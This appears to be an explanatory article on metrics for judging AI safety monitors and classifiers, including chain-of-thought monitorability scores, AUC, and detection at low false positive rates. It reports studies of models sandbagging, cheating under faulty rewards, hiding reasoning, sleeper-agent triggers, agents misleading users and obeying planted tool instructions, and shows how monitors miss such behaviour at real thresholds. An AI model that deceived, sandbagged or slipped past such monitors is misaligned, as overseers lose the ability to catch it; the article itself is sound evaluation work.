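The product of TPR and TNR, called g-mean², was chosen to measure how well a model's reasoning reveals misbehaviour, separately from how often the model misbehaves. *CoT monitorability*, a blog post about this choice, explains why F1 mixes up the two. Suppose a monitor has a TPR and a TNR of 0.99 on every model. Its F1 is 0.99 for a model that misbehaves in 90% of its runs, but 0.66 for one that misbehaves in 1%. (The post gives 0.33, but its own formula gives 0.66.) Judged by F1, the model that misbehaves less would seem harder to monitor,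 while g-mean² is 0.98 for both. F1 also gives a high score to a monitor that flags every run when nearly all of them are bad.

A monitor that always flags has a TNR of 0, and one that never flags has a TPR of 0, so both get a g-mean² of 0. A coin flip doesn't discriminate either, but it gets 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25. A score of 0.25 is therefore no evidence that a monitor can discriminate, and a lower score doesn't prove that it can't. For example, a monitor that catches 20% of misbehaviour and never raises a false alarm scores 0.20, less than the coin flip. Youden's index ranks the two correctly, giving the monitor 0.20 and the coin flip 0.

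The product penalises a low value of either rate more heavily than the average does, but it also stays the same when the two rates are swapped. The classifier in the running example scores 0.60 × 0.98, or 0.59, either way. The blog post gives a similar example as an objection, in which a monitor with a TPR of 0.64 and a TNR of 1.0 scores the same as one with 0.8 for both, although the first misses 36% of misbehaviour and the second 20%.

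### Positives inferred from a change in behaviour

Some monitoring tests have no true label for each response. In *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026) gave models medical questions with an added cue, such as a sentence claiming that most colleagues favour a particular wrong answer. A monitor read only the reasoning and judged whether the cue had influenced the answer. If the model gave that wrong answer, it might have done so without the cue, so nobody can tell whether the response is a positive.

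OpenAI's version of g-mean² for such experiments compares many responses with and without the cue. Suppose a model gives the cued answer in 20% of responses without the cue and in 50% with it. The cue has an effect of 30 percentage points, so at least 30/50, or 60%, of the cued answers in the second group are due to it. Call this share R. The monitor gets full marks if it flags at least that share of the cued answers:

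adjusted TPR = min(1, share of cued answers flagged / R).

If the monitor flags 45% of them, its adjusted TPR is 0.45/0.60, or 0.75.

There are two kinds of negatives: all responses without the cue, and responses with the cue in which the model did not give the cued answer. The formula takes the geometric mean of the two TNRs, so a monitor cannot score well just by passing the easier responses without a cue. If the TNRs are 0.95 and 0.90,

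g-mean² = 0.75 × √(0.95 × 0.90) = 0.69.

*Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) notes that the adjusted TPR is an upper bound on the share of caused answers that the monitor catches. In the example, 60 of every 100 cued answers are due to the cue, and the monitor flags 45. If all 45 flags fall on those 60 answers, the monitor catches 75% of them. But 40 of the flags could fall on the 40 answers the model would have given anyway, which leaves a lower bound of 5 out of 60, or 8%. Collecting more responses would not settle which is true. The paper therefore proposes a second score that uses the lower bound, to check whether an apparent improvement also appears there.

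The adjustment can also give random guessing a high score. If only 20% of the cued answers are due to the cue, a monitor that flags 20% of all responses at random has an adjusted TPR of 1 and two TNRs of 0.8, so its g-mean² is 0.80. The coin-flip score of 0.25 applies only to the simple product.

Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) address another problem with small effects in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*. They sample each question 30 times with the cue and 30 times without, and leave out questions where the cue does not make the target answer more common, because these have no positives to catch. However, a cue with no effect still appears to make the target answer more common about half the time, by chance. Their original method kept all such questions.

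The revised method uses 60% of the samples to decide whether a question's effect is clearly positive (more than 1.96 standard errors above zero) and computes the score from the other 40%. Using the same samples for both steps would select questions where chance had inflated the effect. The revision overturned one of OpenAI's own results. In a test for sandbagging (deliberately performing badly), g-mean² had seemed to fall late in a model's training. Under the new rule, fewer than 10% of the questions qualified from about step 600 onwards, too few to report. Guan and colleagues conclude that the fall came from noise, not from the model hiding its reasoning.

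The score also depends on what counts as a negative. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) studies models trained with a faulty reward, which teaches some of them to cheat on tasks. If the monitor flags a run in which such a model did not cheat, the flag is a false alarm under the intervention version but correct under a second version, which measures whether the reasoning reveals the faulty training. The paper reports both versions because they measure different things.

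### When the two rates move in opposite directions

In *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings*, Duzan and Cooper Stickland (2026) tested whether a monitor detected that an irrelevant detail had changed a model's answer. They either mentioned the detail in passing or told the model to act on it and hide that it had done so. The table shows two of their four tasks: choosing between two everyday options and giving a numerical rating. The TPR is the share of changed answers that the monitor flagged.

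| Task | How the detail appeared | TPR | TNR, detail present | TNR, detail absent | g-mean² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice | In passing | 16.2% | 97.1% | 99.4% | 0.159 |
| Choice | As an instruction | 62.3% | 61.3% | 99.4% | 0.487 |
| Rating | In passing | 57.4% | 71.9% | 99.8% | 0.486 |
| Rating | As an instruction | 68.5% | 52.6% | 99.8% | 0.496 |

For ratings, the instruction raised the TPR by 11 points, but g-mean² rose only from 0.486 to 0.496 because the monitor also raised more false alarms. Duzan and Cooper Stickland attribute many of these to the test itself, because a model that disobeyed the instruction often still discussed it in its reasoning, and the monitor's prompt counts that as influence. G-mean² should reflect the lower TNR, but a reader who saw only g-mean² would conclude that almost nothing had changed.

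They also compare their scores with the 0.7 to 0.8 that OpenAI reported for its own tests. The comparison is only approximate because they count each changed answer as a positive and do not divide the TPR by R. Dividing by R can only raise the score.

On a coding task, the models switched their choice in about 99% of the cases with an instruction, which left only 15 negatives with the detail present. The monitor flagged all 15, so g-mean² would have been 0 despite a TPR of 94.3%. With the TNR from the version that mentioned the detail in passing, g-mean² would have been 0.82. Duzan and Cooper Stickland sensibly report no score. If one of the two groups has no negatives, Lewis-Lim and colleagues set its TNR to 1, so the other group determines the result. This avoids an undefined score but assumes that the monitor would have made no errors on the missing cases.

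Publishing the separate rates often makes the product easier to interpret. *Value Leakage* (2026), which tests whether reasoning reveals that a model's own values have biased its answers, reports the rates behind its g-mean² scores. Both TNRs are at or near 1 for every model, so the differences between models come almost entirely from the adjusted TPR. Lewis-Lim and colleagues instead read the responses to interpret a drop in g-mean², which fell from 0.87 to 0.62 on the medical questions after training made Qwen3-4B reason much more briefly. Among responses that gave the cued answer, the share whose reasoning mentioned the cue only as confirming a clinical argument rose from 11% to 37%. Such reasoning gave the monitor little reason to flag the response.

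Averaging also hides failures in individual tasks or categories. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026), for example, averages g-mean² over tasks and then over categories. If a monitor's rates are both 0.9 in nine categories and it never flags anything in the tenth, its average falls only from 0.81 to 0.73.

### The Matthews correlation coefficient

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) uses all four counts of the confusion matrix. It is the ordinary correlation between true label and verdict when both are written as 0 or 1:

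MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) ranges from −1 to 1, and random flagging gives 0 on average. If a classifier gives every input the same label, the formula divides by zero, and testers usually set the result to 0. In the running example, MCC is 0.36.

MCC can also be written as Youden's index multiplied by a factor that depends on the prevalence, *b*, and the share of all cases that the classifier flags, *f*:

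MCC = (TPR − FPR) × √(*b*(1 − *b*) / (*f*(1 − *f*))).

MCC therefore changes with prevalence even when the two rates stay the same. The next table shows this for the classifier in the running example and for a classifier with those two rates swapped.

| Harmful share | Balanced accuracy, both | g-mean², both | MCC, TPR 60% and TNR 98% | MCC, TPR 98% and TNR 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.79 | 0.59 | 0.36 | 0.12 |
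| 50% | 0.79 | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| 80% | 0.79 | 0.59 | 0.46 | 0.68 |

At a prevalence of 1%, the two classifiers with equal balanced accuracy and g-mean² have different MCCs. The one with fewer false alarms scores higher, and its flags are right far more often. At 80%, the other scores higher. MCC is therefore informative when the test set resembles the messages the classifier will receive in use, but it is a poor basis for comparing results from test sets with different shares of harmful cases. Which of the two classifiers scores higher also depends only on the mix of cases, so at 1% the one that misses 40 harmful messages would still have the higher MCC even if the operator cared far more about misses than about false alarms.

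## How AUC can stay high when the alarm does not work

Accuracy, F1, balanced accuracy and MCC describe a classifier at one threshold. Many reports instead give AUC, the area under the ROC curve, which combines the results at every threshold. AUC measures how well the scores rank harmful cases above harmless ones. It does not change with prevalence, and a classifier that gives every case the same score gets 0.5. But an operator runs a classifier at one threshold, and even a classifier with an AUC close to 1 can miss most harmful cases at that threshold.

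### From scores to a curve

ROC stands for "receiver operating characteristic", a name that comes from wartime radar. To draw the curve, as *Common Limitations of Image Processing Metrics* (2021) explains, a tester sorts the cases from the highest score to the lowest and treats each score in turn as the threshold. Each threshold gives one TPR and one FPR. Here are the results for five messages, two of them harmful:

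| Threshold (flag this score and above) | Label of the message with this score | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | Harmful | 1/2 | 0 |
| 0.7 | Harmless | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| 0.6 | Harmful | 1 | 1/3 |
| 0.3 | Harmless | 1 | 2/3 |
| 0.1 | Harmless | 1 | 1 |

The plot has FPR on the horizontal axis and TPR on the vertical axis. The curve starts in the bottom left corner, where the threshold is so high that the classifier flags nothing. As the threshold falls, the curve goes up by 1/2 at each harmful message and right by 1/3 at each harmless one, and it ends in the top right corner. The area under it is 1/3 × 1/2 + 2/3 × 1 = 5/6, or about 0.83.

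Comparing the messages in pairs gives the same number. Each step to the right belongs to one harmless message, and the height of the curve at that step is the share of harmful messages that scored higher. The five messages form six pairs of one harmful and one harmless message, and the harmful one has the higher score in five of them. The exception is the pair with scores 0.6 and 0.7. AUC is therefore the chance that a random harmful case scores above a random harmless one. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, writes it with ties counting half:

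AUC = P(S₊ > S₋) + ½ P(S₊ = S₋),

where S₊ is the score of a random harmful case and S₋ that of a random harmless one. A perfect ranking gets 1.

### AUC does not depend on the threshold in use

This formula uses only the order of the scores, so any change that keeps the order leaves AUC unchanged. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Dividing all of the model's probabilities by 100 would leave its AUC at 0.91, but no patient could then reach the 10% threshold that experts often recommend for more extensive surgery.

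The same would happen to a safety classifier with a threshold of 0.5. After the division, its highest possible score would be 0.01, so it would pass every message. This collapsed classifier would have a TPR and FPR of 0, but its AUC would still be excellent.

An ordinary software update can shift a classifier's scores. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) studied probes, which are simple classifiers that read a language model's internal activations. They set each probe's threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then replaced the language model with an updated public version without changing the probe or its threshold. The table shows two of the 18 combinations of update and dataset they tested.

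| Update | FPR before | FPR after | TPR before | TPR after | AUC before | AUC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B v0.1, base model to Instruct | 1.0% | 15.1% | 39.6% | 79.1% | 0.917 | 0.911 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, v0.1 to v0.2 | about 1% | under 0.1% | 73.8% | 36.5% | 0.978 | 0.973 |

On the 9,900 harmless messages in the running example, the first update would raise false alarms from about 100 to about 1,500. The second update would halve the number of harmful messages caught, but the operator would see only a drop in false alarms.

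The FPR at least doubled in ten of the 18 combinations and fell by more than half in one, but AUC never changed by more than 0.0058. Shire and Kim also tried a check that raises a warning if AUC falls by at least 0.05 or is below 0.70, and it raised no warnings in any combination. AUC did correctly reflect that the scores still separated harmful from harmless prompts. In all nine combinations of the study's first phase, setting a new threshold on stored harmless prompts brought the FPR back to about 1%.

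### AUC computed from yes/no verdicts

Some guard models give only a verdict, which amounts to a score of 0 or 1, so many pairs of harmful and harmless messages tie. In the running example, a random harmful message scores higher than a random harmless one if the classifier flags the first and passes the second, which has a probability of 0.60 × 0.98 = 0.588. The two tie if the classifier flags both (0.60 × 0.02 = 0.012) or passes both (0.40 × 0.98 = 0.392). Ties count half, so the AUC is 0.588 + (0.012 + 0.392)/2 = 0.79.

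This is the classifier's balanced accuracy. In general,

TPR × TNR + ½ [TPR × (1 − TNR) + (1 − TPR) × TNR] = (TPR + TNR) / 2.

*A Review of Machine Learning Techniques in Imbalanced Data and Future Trends* (2023) defines AUC as the right-hand side, but the two are equal only for yes/no verdicts. A ROC curve drawn from verdicts has one point between its two corners, joined to them by straight lines. A curve drawn from the underlying scores usually rises above those lines and so has a larger area under it. If one guard model outputs verdicts and another outputs scores, the second can therefore have a higher AUC even when both have the same TPR and FPR at the threshold in use. A report that compares them should state whether each AUC was calculated from verdicts or scores.

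### A score that detects only the topic

AUC can also be high because the classifier detects something that is merely correlated with harm in the test set. Suppose 90% of the harmful messages in the running example are about weapons and 10% are about cookery, and these proportions are reversed among the harmless messages. The classifier gives every message about weapons a high score and flags it, and gives every message about cookery a low score.

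| Messages | Harmful | Harmful flagged | Harmless | Harmless flagged | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic A | 90 | 90 | 990 | 990 | 100% | 100% |
| Topic B | 10 | 0 | 8,910 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| All | 100 | 90 | 9,900 | 990 | 90% | 10% |

Within each topic, all scores are the same and the AUC is 0.50. The overall AUC is much higher because most pairs combine a harmful message about weapons with a harmless one about cookery. *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (2022), a study of clinical machine learning, gives a formula that splits the overall AUC into such parts:

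| Harmful message from | Harmless message from | Share of pairs | Chance that the harmful one scores higher, ties counting half |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 | 1 |
| A | A | 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 | 0.5 |
| B | B | 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 | 0.5 |
| B | A | 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 | 0 |

The overall AUC is 0.81 × 1 + 0.18 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 0 = 0.90.

Here the problem is visible only when TPR and FPR are reported for each topic. Those rates show that the classifier labels messages on one topic "unsafe" and messages on the other "safe", regardless of whether they are harmful. The overall TPR of 90% and FPR of 10% hide this, because they give a balanced accuracy of 0.90, better than the 0.79 of the classifier in the running example. The flags are still somewhat useful on this mix of messages, since 8.3% of flagged messages are harmful, compared with 1% of all messages. But a list of weapon-related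 words would work as well, and on a forum for hunters the classifier would flag nearly everything.

*ROC Curves for Spatial Point Patterns and Presence-Absence Data* (2025) contains an example of the same effect, a form of Simpson's paradox. The task is to predict where points lie on a map. Using east-west position as the predictor gives an AUC of 0.73 for the whole map, but 0.47 and 0.50 within its two halves, because one half contains more points than the other.

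*Bayesian nonparametric inference for the covariate-adjusted ROC curve* (2018) points out that pooling can also make a good classifier look worse. Suppose a classifier ranks messages perfectly within each of two topics, but scores every message on one topic above every message on the other. If each topic supplies half of the harmful and half of the harmless messages, the overall AUC is only 0.75. The classifier needs a separate threshold for each topic.

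The covariate-adjusted ROC curve of Janes and Pepe corrects both kinds of distortion. *ROCnReg* (2020), which describes a software package for ROC analysis, includes this method. At each FPR, the method sets a separate threshold for each subgroup so that every subgroup has that FPR, then averages the subgroups' TPRs, weighted by their shares of the positive cases. The area under the adjusted curve would be 0.50 for the classifier that detects only the topic and 1 for the classifier that ranks perfectly within topics. However, an operator who uses one threshold for all messages will not get the performance that the adjusted curve describes, and still needs each topic's TPR and FPR at that threshold.

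The adjustment is impossible if all the harmful prompts in a test set come from one collection and all the harmless ones from another. A classifier could then reach an AUC of 1 by recognising the style of each collection, and comparing prompts within a collection could not reveal this because each contains only one label. *POLY-GUARD* reduces this risk by including matched unsafe and safe examples.

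### High AUC with few cases caught

Even without any confusion of topics, AUC depends very little on the low-FPR part of the curve, which most operators use. Suppose a classifier ranks 198 harmless messages at the top, then all 100 harmful ones, then the other 9,702 harmless ones. Each harmful message outranks 98% of the harmless ones, so the AUC is 0.98. But the TPR is 0 at an FPR of 1%, and a team that reads the 198 highest-scoring messages will find nothing harmful.

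FPRs from 0% to 2% take up only 2% of the width of the ROC plot, so catching no harmful messages in that range lowers AUC by at most 0.02. But when only 1% of messages are harmful, the operator has to keep the FPR in that range. At an FPR of 10%, 10,000 messages would produce 990 false alarms and at most 100 correct alarms.

Gao tested how much this matters for monitors that read a language model's activations. In three separate tests, monitors predicted whether a message described a high-stakes situation, whether a model would refuse a request, and whether an agent would carry out instructions planted in the results from its tools. The third test used the AgentDojo benchmark. Gao set the thresholds in advance on separate cases, once for an FPR of at most 5% and once for at most 10%. The first two rows below are for monitors that combine activations with features of the text, and the third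 is for a monitor that uses activations averaged over the whole request.

| What the monitor predicts | AUC | Detected at 5% setting | Actual FPR | Detected at 10% setting | Actual FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes message | 0.957 | 64.2% | 0.7% | 74.2% | 2.3% |
| Refusal | 0.935 | 71.9% | 2.4% | 78.2% | 9.1% |
| Agent follows planted instructions | 0.922 | 0% | 0% | 10.5% | 0% |

In the first row, the monitor caught 64.2% at an actual FPR of about 0.7%, well below the 5% limit. Gao chose each threshold so that the FPR would stay within its limit with 95% confidence, and with few harmless cases to set it on, the threshold had to be very strict. The monitor would have caught more at an actual FPR of 5%, so part of the gap between its AUC of 0.957 and its detection rate of 64% comes from the strict threshold rather than poor ranking.

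In the AgentDojo test, the monitor detected none of the 38 positive cases at the 5% setting and 4 at the 10% setting. Gao calls this result "support-insufficient" because the study plan required at least 40 positive cases. Even if the test had included two more and the monitor had caught both, it would have detected only 2 of 40 at the 5% setting.

The AUC of 0.922 is for single attempts by the agent, while the detection rate is for whole cases, which is a better reason for caution. A case groups up to ten attempts at the same task, and a false alarm on any safe attempt counts against the case. If each of ten attempts had an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, about 40% of the cases would have at least one. The threshold for single attempts must therefore allow far fewer than 5% false alarms. The other monitors in this test had AUCs of only about 0.79 to 0.80 when Gao scored whole cases.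 Two of them had FPRs of 18.7% and 20.0% at the setting meant to give 10%, probably because the calibration cases differed from the test cases.

Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDecept*, found a similar gap in monitors for dishonest reports. Their benchmark gives AI agents everyday tasks, such as returning a purchase, under pressures that tempt them to mislead the user about what they did. A language model compares each agent's report with the record of its actions, and the model's judgments serve as the true labels. The researchers ran the transcripts through an open model and trained probes on its activations. One probe looks for explicit false claims, and a combined detector also covers concealment and evasive wording.

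| Target | Positive / negative runs | AUC | TPR at 1% FPR | TPR at 2% FPR | TPR at 5% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False claims | 37 / 295 | 0.979 | 18.9% | 56.8% | 100% |
| All three kinds | 39 / 293 | 0.943 | 17.9% | 35.9% | 74.4% |

With small changes in threshold, the probe catches 7, 21 or all 37 of the runs with false claims. A reader who knew only the AUC of 0.979 could not tell whether it would catch a fifth of them or all of them.

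Here too the units differ. The TPR counts whole runs, but the FPR counts single turns. Runs in the benchmark average 16 turns, so an honest run has many chances to set off a false alarm, and the share of honest runs with an alarm could be well above 1%. The AUC limits this share. If a share *f* of the honest runs set off an alarm at the strictest threshold, the curve cannot rise above 0.189 before it reaches *f*, so the AUC can be at most 1 − 0.811*f*. With an AUC of 0.979, *f* cannot be more than about 2.6%. The low detection rate at the 1% setting therefore describes a strict alarm, though the share of honest runs it flags may be somewhat above 1%.

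### Reporting detection at a stated false positive rate

One remedy is to report the TPR at a few low FPRs, such as 0.1%, 1% and 5%. The idea came to AI safety from research on privacy attacks, which test whether a particular person's data was used to train a model. An attack that exposes a few people with certainty is dangerous even if it only guesses about everyone else, but its AUC can be as low as that of a harmless attack.

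Two classifiers with the same AUC can catch very different shares of harmful messages at a low FPR, as two made-up examples show. The first scores 20% of harmful messages above every harmless one and scores the rest no differently from harmless messages, so its AUC is 0.20 × 1 + 0.80 × 0.5 = 0.60. The second also has an AUC of 0.60, but its scores for harmful and harmless messages follow bell curves of the same width, with the harmful curve centred slightly higher. At an FPR of 1%, the first catches about 21% of harmful messages and the second about 2.5%.

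An exchange in 2024 brought this recommendation to probes for misaligned AI. Anthropic researchers had published probes that detect when a "sleeper agent", a model deliberately trained to misbehave on a trigger, is about to do so. Their AUCs were between 97% and 99%. A reader with a background in privacy research praised the post for enlarging the part of the ROC plot below 5% FPR, but asked for the TPR at 0.1%, 1% and 5%, and for a plot with logarithmic scales on both axes. A reply supplied both. The table applies the probe's rates to the 10,000 messages of the running example:

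| FPR | TPR of the probe | Harmful messages caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 25.6% | 26 | 10 | 72% |
| 1% | 89.5% | 89 or 90 | 99 | 47% |
| 5% | 96.8% | 97 | 495 | 16% |

The probe works very well at an FPR of 1%, but an operator who could handle only ten false alarms would miss three quarters of the harmful messages. On an ordinary ROC plot, the first two rows both fall in the leftmost 1% of the width. A logarithmic FPR axis gives the range from 0.1% to 1% as much space as the range from 10% to 100%.

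Other developers of monitors now publish similar figures. The *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026), which describes probes that monitor a language model as it writes, gives an AUC of 0.853 alongside a TPR of 51.7% at an FPR of up to 10%, 32.4% at up to 5% and 12.0% at up to 1%. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) reports AUC together with the TPR at FPRs of 1%, 5% and 10%, on the grounds that most real prompts are harmless and even a modest FPR can make a safeguard unusable. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) found that prompt-attack detectors with average AUCs of up to 0.962 caught at most 41.6% of attacks on average at an FPR of 1%. They recommend giving the TPR for each type of attack, with AUC as a complement.

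The choice of measure can also affect which classifier a developer builds. Gao retrained the refusal monitor to do well only at FPRs below 10%. Its AUC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but its detection rate at the 10% setting rose from 77.8% to 81.1%, with fewer false alarms. A developer who selected by AUC would have rejected the retrained monitor, which worked better at that setting. This result was exploratory, and training for a specific FPR range does not always help. A version trained for FPRs below 5% detected 57.4% at the 5% setting, compared with 71.9% for the original.

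Measuring an FPR as low as 0.1% also requires thousands of harmless cases. AgentDecept, for example, has only 295 negative runs, which is far too few.

### Precision-recall curves

Other researchers prefer the precision-recall curve, which plots precision against TPR at each threshold. Testers usually calculate the area under this curve (AUPRC) as average precision. They compute the precision using each harmful case's score as the threshold, then average the results.

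Average precision drops sharply when there are false alarms at the top of the ranking. The classifier that ranked 198 harmless messages above all the harmful ones has an AUC of 0.98 but an average precision of only 0.19. *Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation* (2023) argues more generally that large numbers of true negatives can make AUC insensitive to small changes in performance on a rare positive class. These are the changes that matter to a team that reads flagged messages from the top down.

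However, average precision depends on prevalence. If harmful messages were as common as harmless ones and the ROC curve stayed the same, the average precision of that classifier would rise from 0.19 to 0.92. The average precision of a random ranking also changes, because it roughly equals the prevalence. The probes in the *SingProbe Technical Report*, for instance, have an average precision of 0.915. If their actual FPRs were close to the stated limits, the reported precision and TPR imply that about 70% of the test cases were harmful, so a random ranking would have scored about 0.70.

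McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, dispute the common belief that AUPRC is better whenever positive cases are rare. They show that both areas are averages of false positive rates, with different weights:

AUC = 1 − average of FPR(*t*)

AUPRC = 1 − (1 − prevalence) × average of [FPR(*t*) / share of cases flagged at *t*].

Both formulas average over thresholds *t* equal to the scores of the harmful cases. The second divides by the share of cases flagged, which gives more weight to false positives at high thresholds, where the classifier flags few cases.

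Swapping a harmful message with the harmless one ranked just above it corrects a single mistake. In the running example, this always raises AUC by 1/(100 × 9,900), or about one millionth, but the gain in average precision depends on where the swap happens. If the two messages are at the very top of the ranking, the precision at that harmful message goes from 1/2 to 1, and average precision rises by 0.005. If the 80th harmful message moves from rank 1,000 to rank 999, average precision rises by less than one millionth, about 1/6,000 of the first gain.

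Whether this is desirable depends on what the classifier is for. McDermott and colleagues recommend AUPRC when false positives are expensive and fairness between groups is not a concern, for example in choosing a few candidate molecules for costly laboratory tests. They recommend AUC for comparing models when nobody yet knows how people will use them, and for early cancer screening, where the most serious mistake is giving a positive case a low score. A moderation team that can read 300 messages a day is in a similar position to the laboratory, while a monitor for rare catastrophic actions may be more like cancer screening.

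The researchers also warn that AUPRC can favour groups in which positive cases are common. They simulated two groups, one with 5% positive cases and the other with 1%, and repeatedly kept the best of several random changes to the scores. Choosing by AUPRC lowered the AUC of the 1% group, while choosing by overall AUC improved both groups. The results on real data were weaker and mixed where the groups had similar prevalence. A developer who selects a safety classifier by AUPRC therefore risks improving the categories in which harm is common and neglecting those in which it is rare.

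Their search of more than 1.5 million papers found 424 that made the claim about rare positives. Of these, 167 cited no source and 135 cited only works that do not make the claim. The work these papers cited most often argues that precision-recall curves can be more informative when positives are rare, but it does not claim this about the area under them. The distinction is useful because an operator can look up a particular threshold on a curve but not from the area under it.

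### The defence of AUC

Van Calster and colleagues write that "there are no grounds to call AUROC misleading" (AUROC is another abbreviation for AUC). In their view, critics fault it for not doing something it was not designed to do. It measures discrimination, the ability to give higher scores to positive cases, and can be read as the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. The costs of errors and the rarity of positive cases are separate matters. Even when a disease is rare, missing a case can be far worse than raising a false alarm. *Area under the ROC Curve has the Most Consistent Evaluation* (2024) adds that AUC does not vary with prevalence, which makes it suitable for comparing results from different test sets.

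They object to AUPRC because it mixes discrimination with misclassification costs without stating those costs. They also reject minimum values for sensitivity or specificity, and partial areas that cover only the acceptable part of the ROC curve. Requiring a model to find at least 90% of cancers, for example, could lead to very different thresholds depending on the prevalence and specificity.

ADNEX shows why a low FPR is not always the right target. The 10% threshold means doctors accept up to nine unnecessary operations for each malignant tumour they treat properly. At that threshold, the model identified 414 of 434 malignant tumours (a TPR of 95%) and flagged 164 of 460 benign ones (an FPR of 36%). Its TPR at an FPR of 1% would describe a threshold that few surgeons would choose. A higher FPR may also suit a safety team that can easily send flagged messages to a second, more accurate check.

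This is a strong argument against a single required FPR, but a weaker one against a table with several. A company that publishes a classifier for thousands of customers cannot know how serious an error is for each of them. If it reports the TPR at three FPRs, each customer can at least pick the row closest to its needs. A customer who can tolerate an FPR of 36% would need another row.

Researchers have had a similar dispute about metrics for medical images. *Metrics Reloaded* (Maier-Hein, Reinke and colleagues, 2022) gives the recommendations of a large group of experts, including Van Calster and Collins. It includes an example with an AUC of 0.95 and an average precision of 0.32, and advises reporting both metrics if it is unclear which suits the task. Van Calster and colleagues are stricter about models that support medical decisions, but make no claims about tasks such as finding lesions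 in an image, where nobody can count the true negatives.

The two sides of the dispute partly agree. Tehabsim and colleagues keep AUC as a measure of ranking, and Van Calster and colleagues accept that no value of AUC is high enough to show that a model is useful. They recommend publishing AUC with a calibration plot, which compares predicted probabilities with actual frequencies; a plot of the scores of positive and negative cases; and a measure of usefulness such as net benefit, which weighs true positives against false positives by their consequences. The journal version, *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (2025), recommends the same set.

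The plots matter because AUPRC and the TPR at a fixed FPR, like AUC, can miss a change in the scale of the scores. If someone divided every score by 100, average precision would stay the same, and so would the TPR at an FPR of 1% if the tester chose the threshold afresh on the test set. A calibration plot would reveal the fault, since messages with a score of 0.009 would turn out to be harmful about 90% of the time if the original scores were accurate probabilities. The raw scores of many probes are not probabilities, so this check does not apply to them. An operator can still measure TPR and FPR at the threshold in use, as Shire and Kim did. In the example above, both would be 0.

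## Carrying measured rates to a different share of harmful cases

Precision, the share of flags that are correct, depends on the TPR and FPR at the threshold in use and on how common harmful messages are. Harmful messages may be far rarer in live traffic than in the test set. If the two rates stay the same, an operator who has measured them can calculate precision for any prevalence.

### Precision at a new prevalence

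The classifier in the running example has a TPR of 60% and an FPR of 2%. The table applies these rates to 10,000 messages at three different shares of harmful messages.

| Harmful share | Harmful messages | Caught | Harmless messages | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5,000 | 3,000 | 5,000 | 100 | 97% |
| 1% | 100 | 60 | 9,900 | 198 | 23% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 6 | 9,990 | 200 | 3% |

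The number of catches falls by a factor of ten from the second row to the third. The number of false alarms hardly changes, because almost all the messages in both rows are harmless.

Dividing the counts by the number of messages gives a formula, with *b* for the prevalence:

precision = *b* × TPR / [*b* × TPR + (1 − *b*) × FPR].

Bayes' rule converts P(flagged | harmful) into P(harmful | flagged). It also makes results from different test sets comparable. Llama-Guard-3-8B had a precision of 84% on the Taiwanese prompts, of which 20% were unsafe. With the same TPR and FPR, its precision would be about 18% if 1% of the prompts were unsafe.

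*Bayesian analysis of the prevalence bias* (Le Folgoc, Baltatzis and colleagues, 2021) describes a neural network trained to recognise malignant lung nodules from facts such as the patient's age and the nodule's diameter. The data contained 357 malignant and 322 benign nodules, and the network was right about 75% of the time on both kinds. About 77% of the nodules it flagged as malignant in these data would therefore be malignant. If one nodule in 100 were malignant, the network would flag about a quarter of all nodules, but only 3% of those flagged would be malignant.

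### Likelihood ratios

The same calculation is shorter with odds. A prevalence of 1% means odds of 1 to 99 that a message is harmful. A flag multiplies these odds by the positive likelihood ratio. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) defines this ratio as sensitivity divided by 1 minus specificity, which is TPR/FPR. In the running example the ratio is 0.60/0.02 = 30, so the odds after a flag are 30 to 99, a probability of 23%. If the prevalence is 0.1%, the odds are 1 to 999 before a flag and 30 to 999 after it, a probability of 3%.

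If the classifier passes a message, the multiplier is the negative likelihood ratio, (1 − TPR)/TNR. Here it is 0.40/0.98, or 0.41, so the chance that the message is harmful falls from 1% to 0.4%. For a collapsed classifier, both ratios are about 1, so the verdict barely changes the odds.

For half of all flags to be correct, the positive likelihood ratio has to be 99 at a prevalence of 1%, and 999 at 0.1%. Catching more harmful messages doesn't help much. If the classifier in the running example caught all of them at the same FPR, the ratio would rise only from 30 to 50, and precision at 0.1% prevalence would rise from 2.9% to 4.8%. For half of its flags to be correct at that prevalence with the TPR still at 60%, the FPR would have to fall to about 0.06%.

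### Estimating prevalence from the flag rate

An operator may also want to know how much harmful content there is, given how much the classifier flags. The classifier in the running example flags 258 of 10,000 messages, or 2.58%, although only 1% are harmful. The flag rate combines catches and false alarms:

flag rate = prevalence × TPR + (1 − prevalence) × FPR.

Solving for prevalence gives

prevalence = (flag rate + TNR − 1) / (TPR + TNR − 1).

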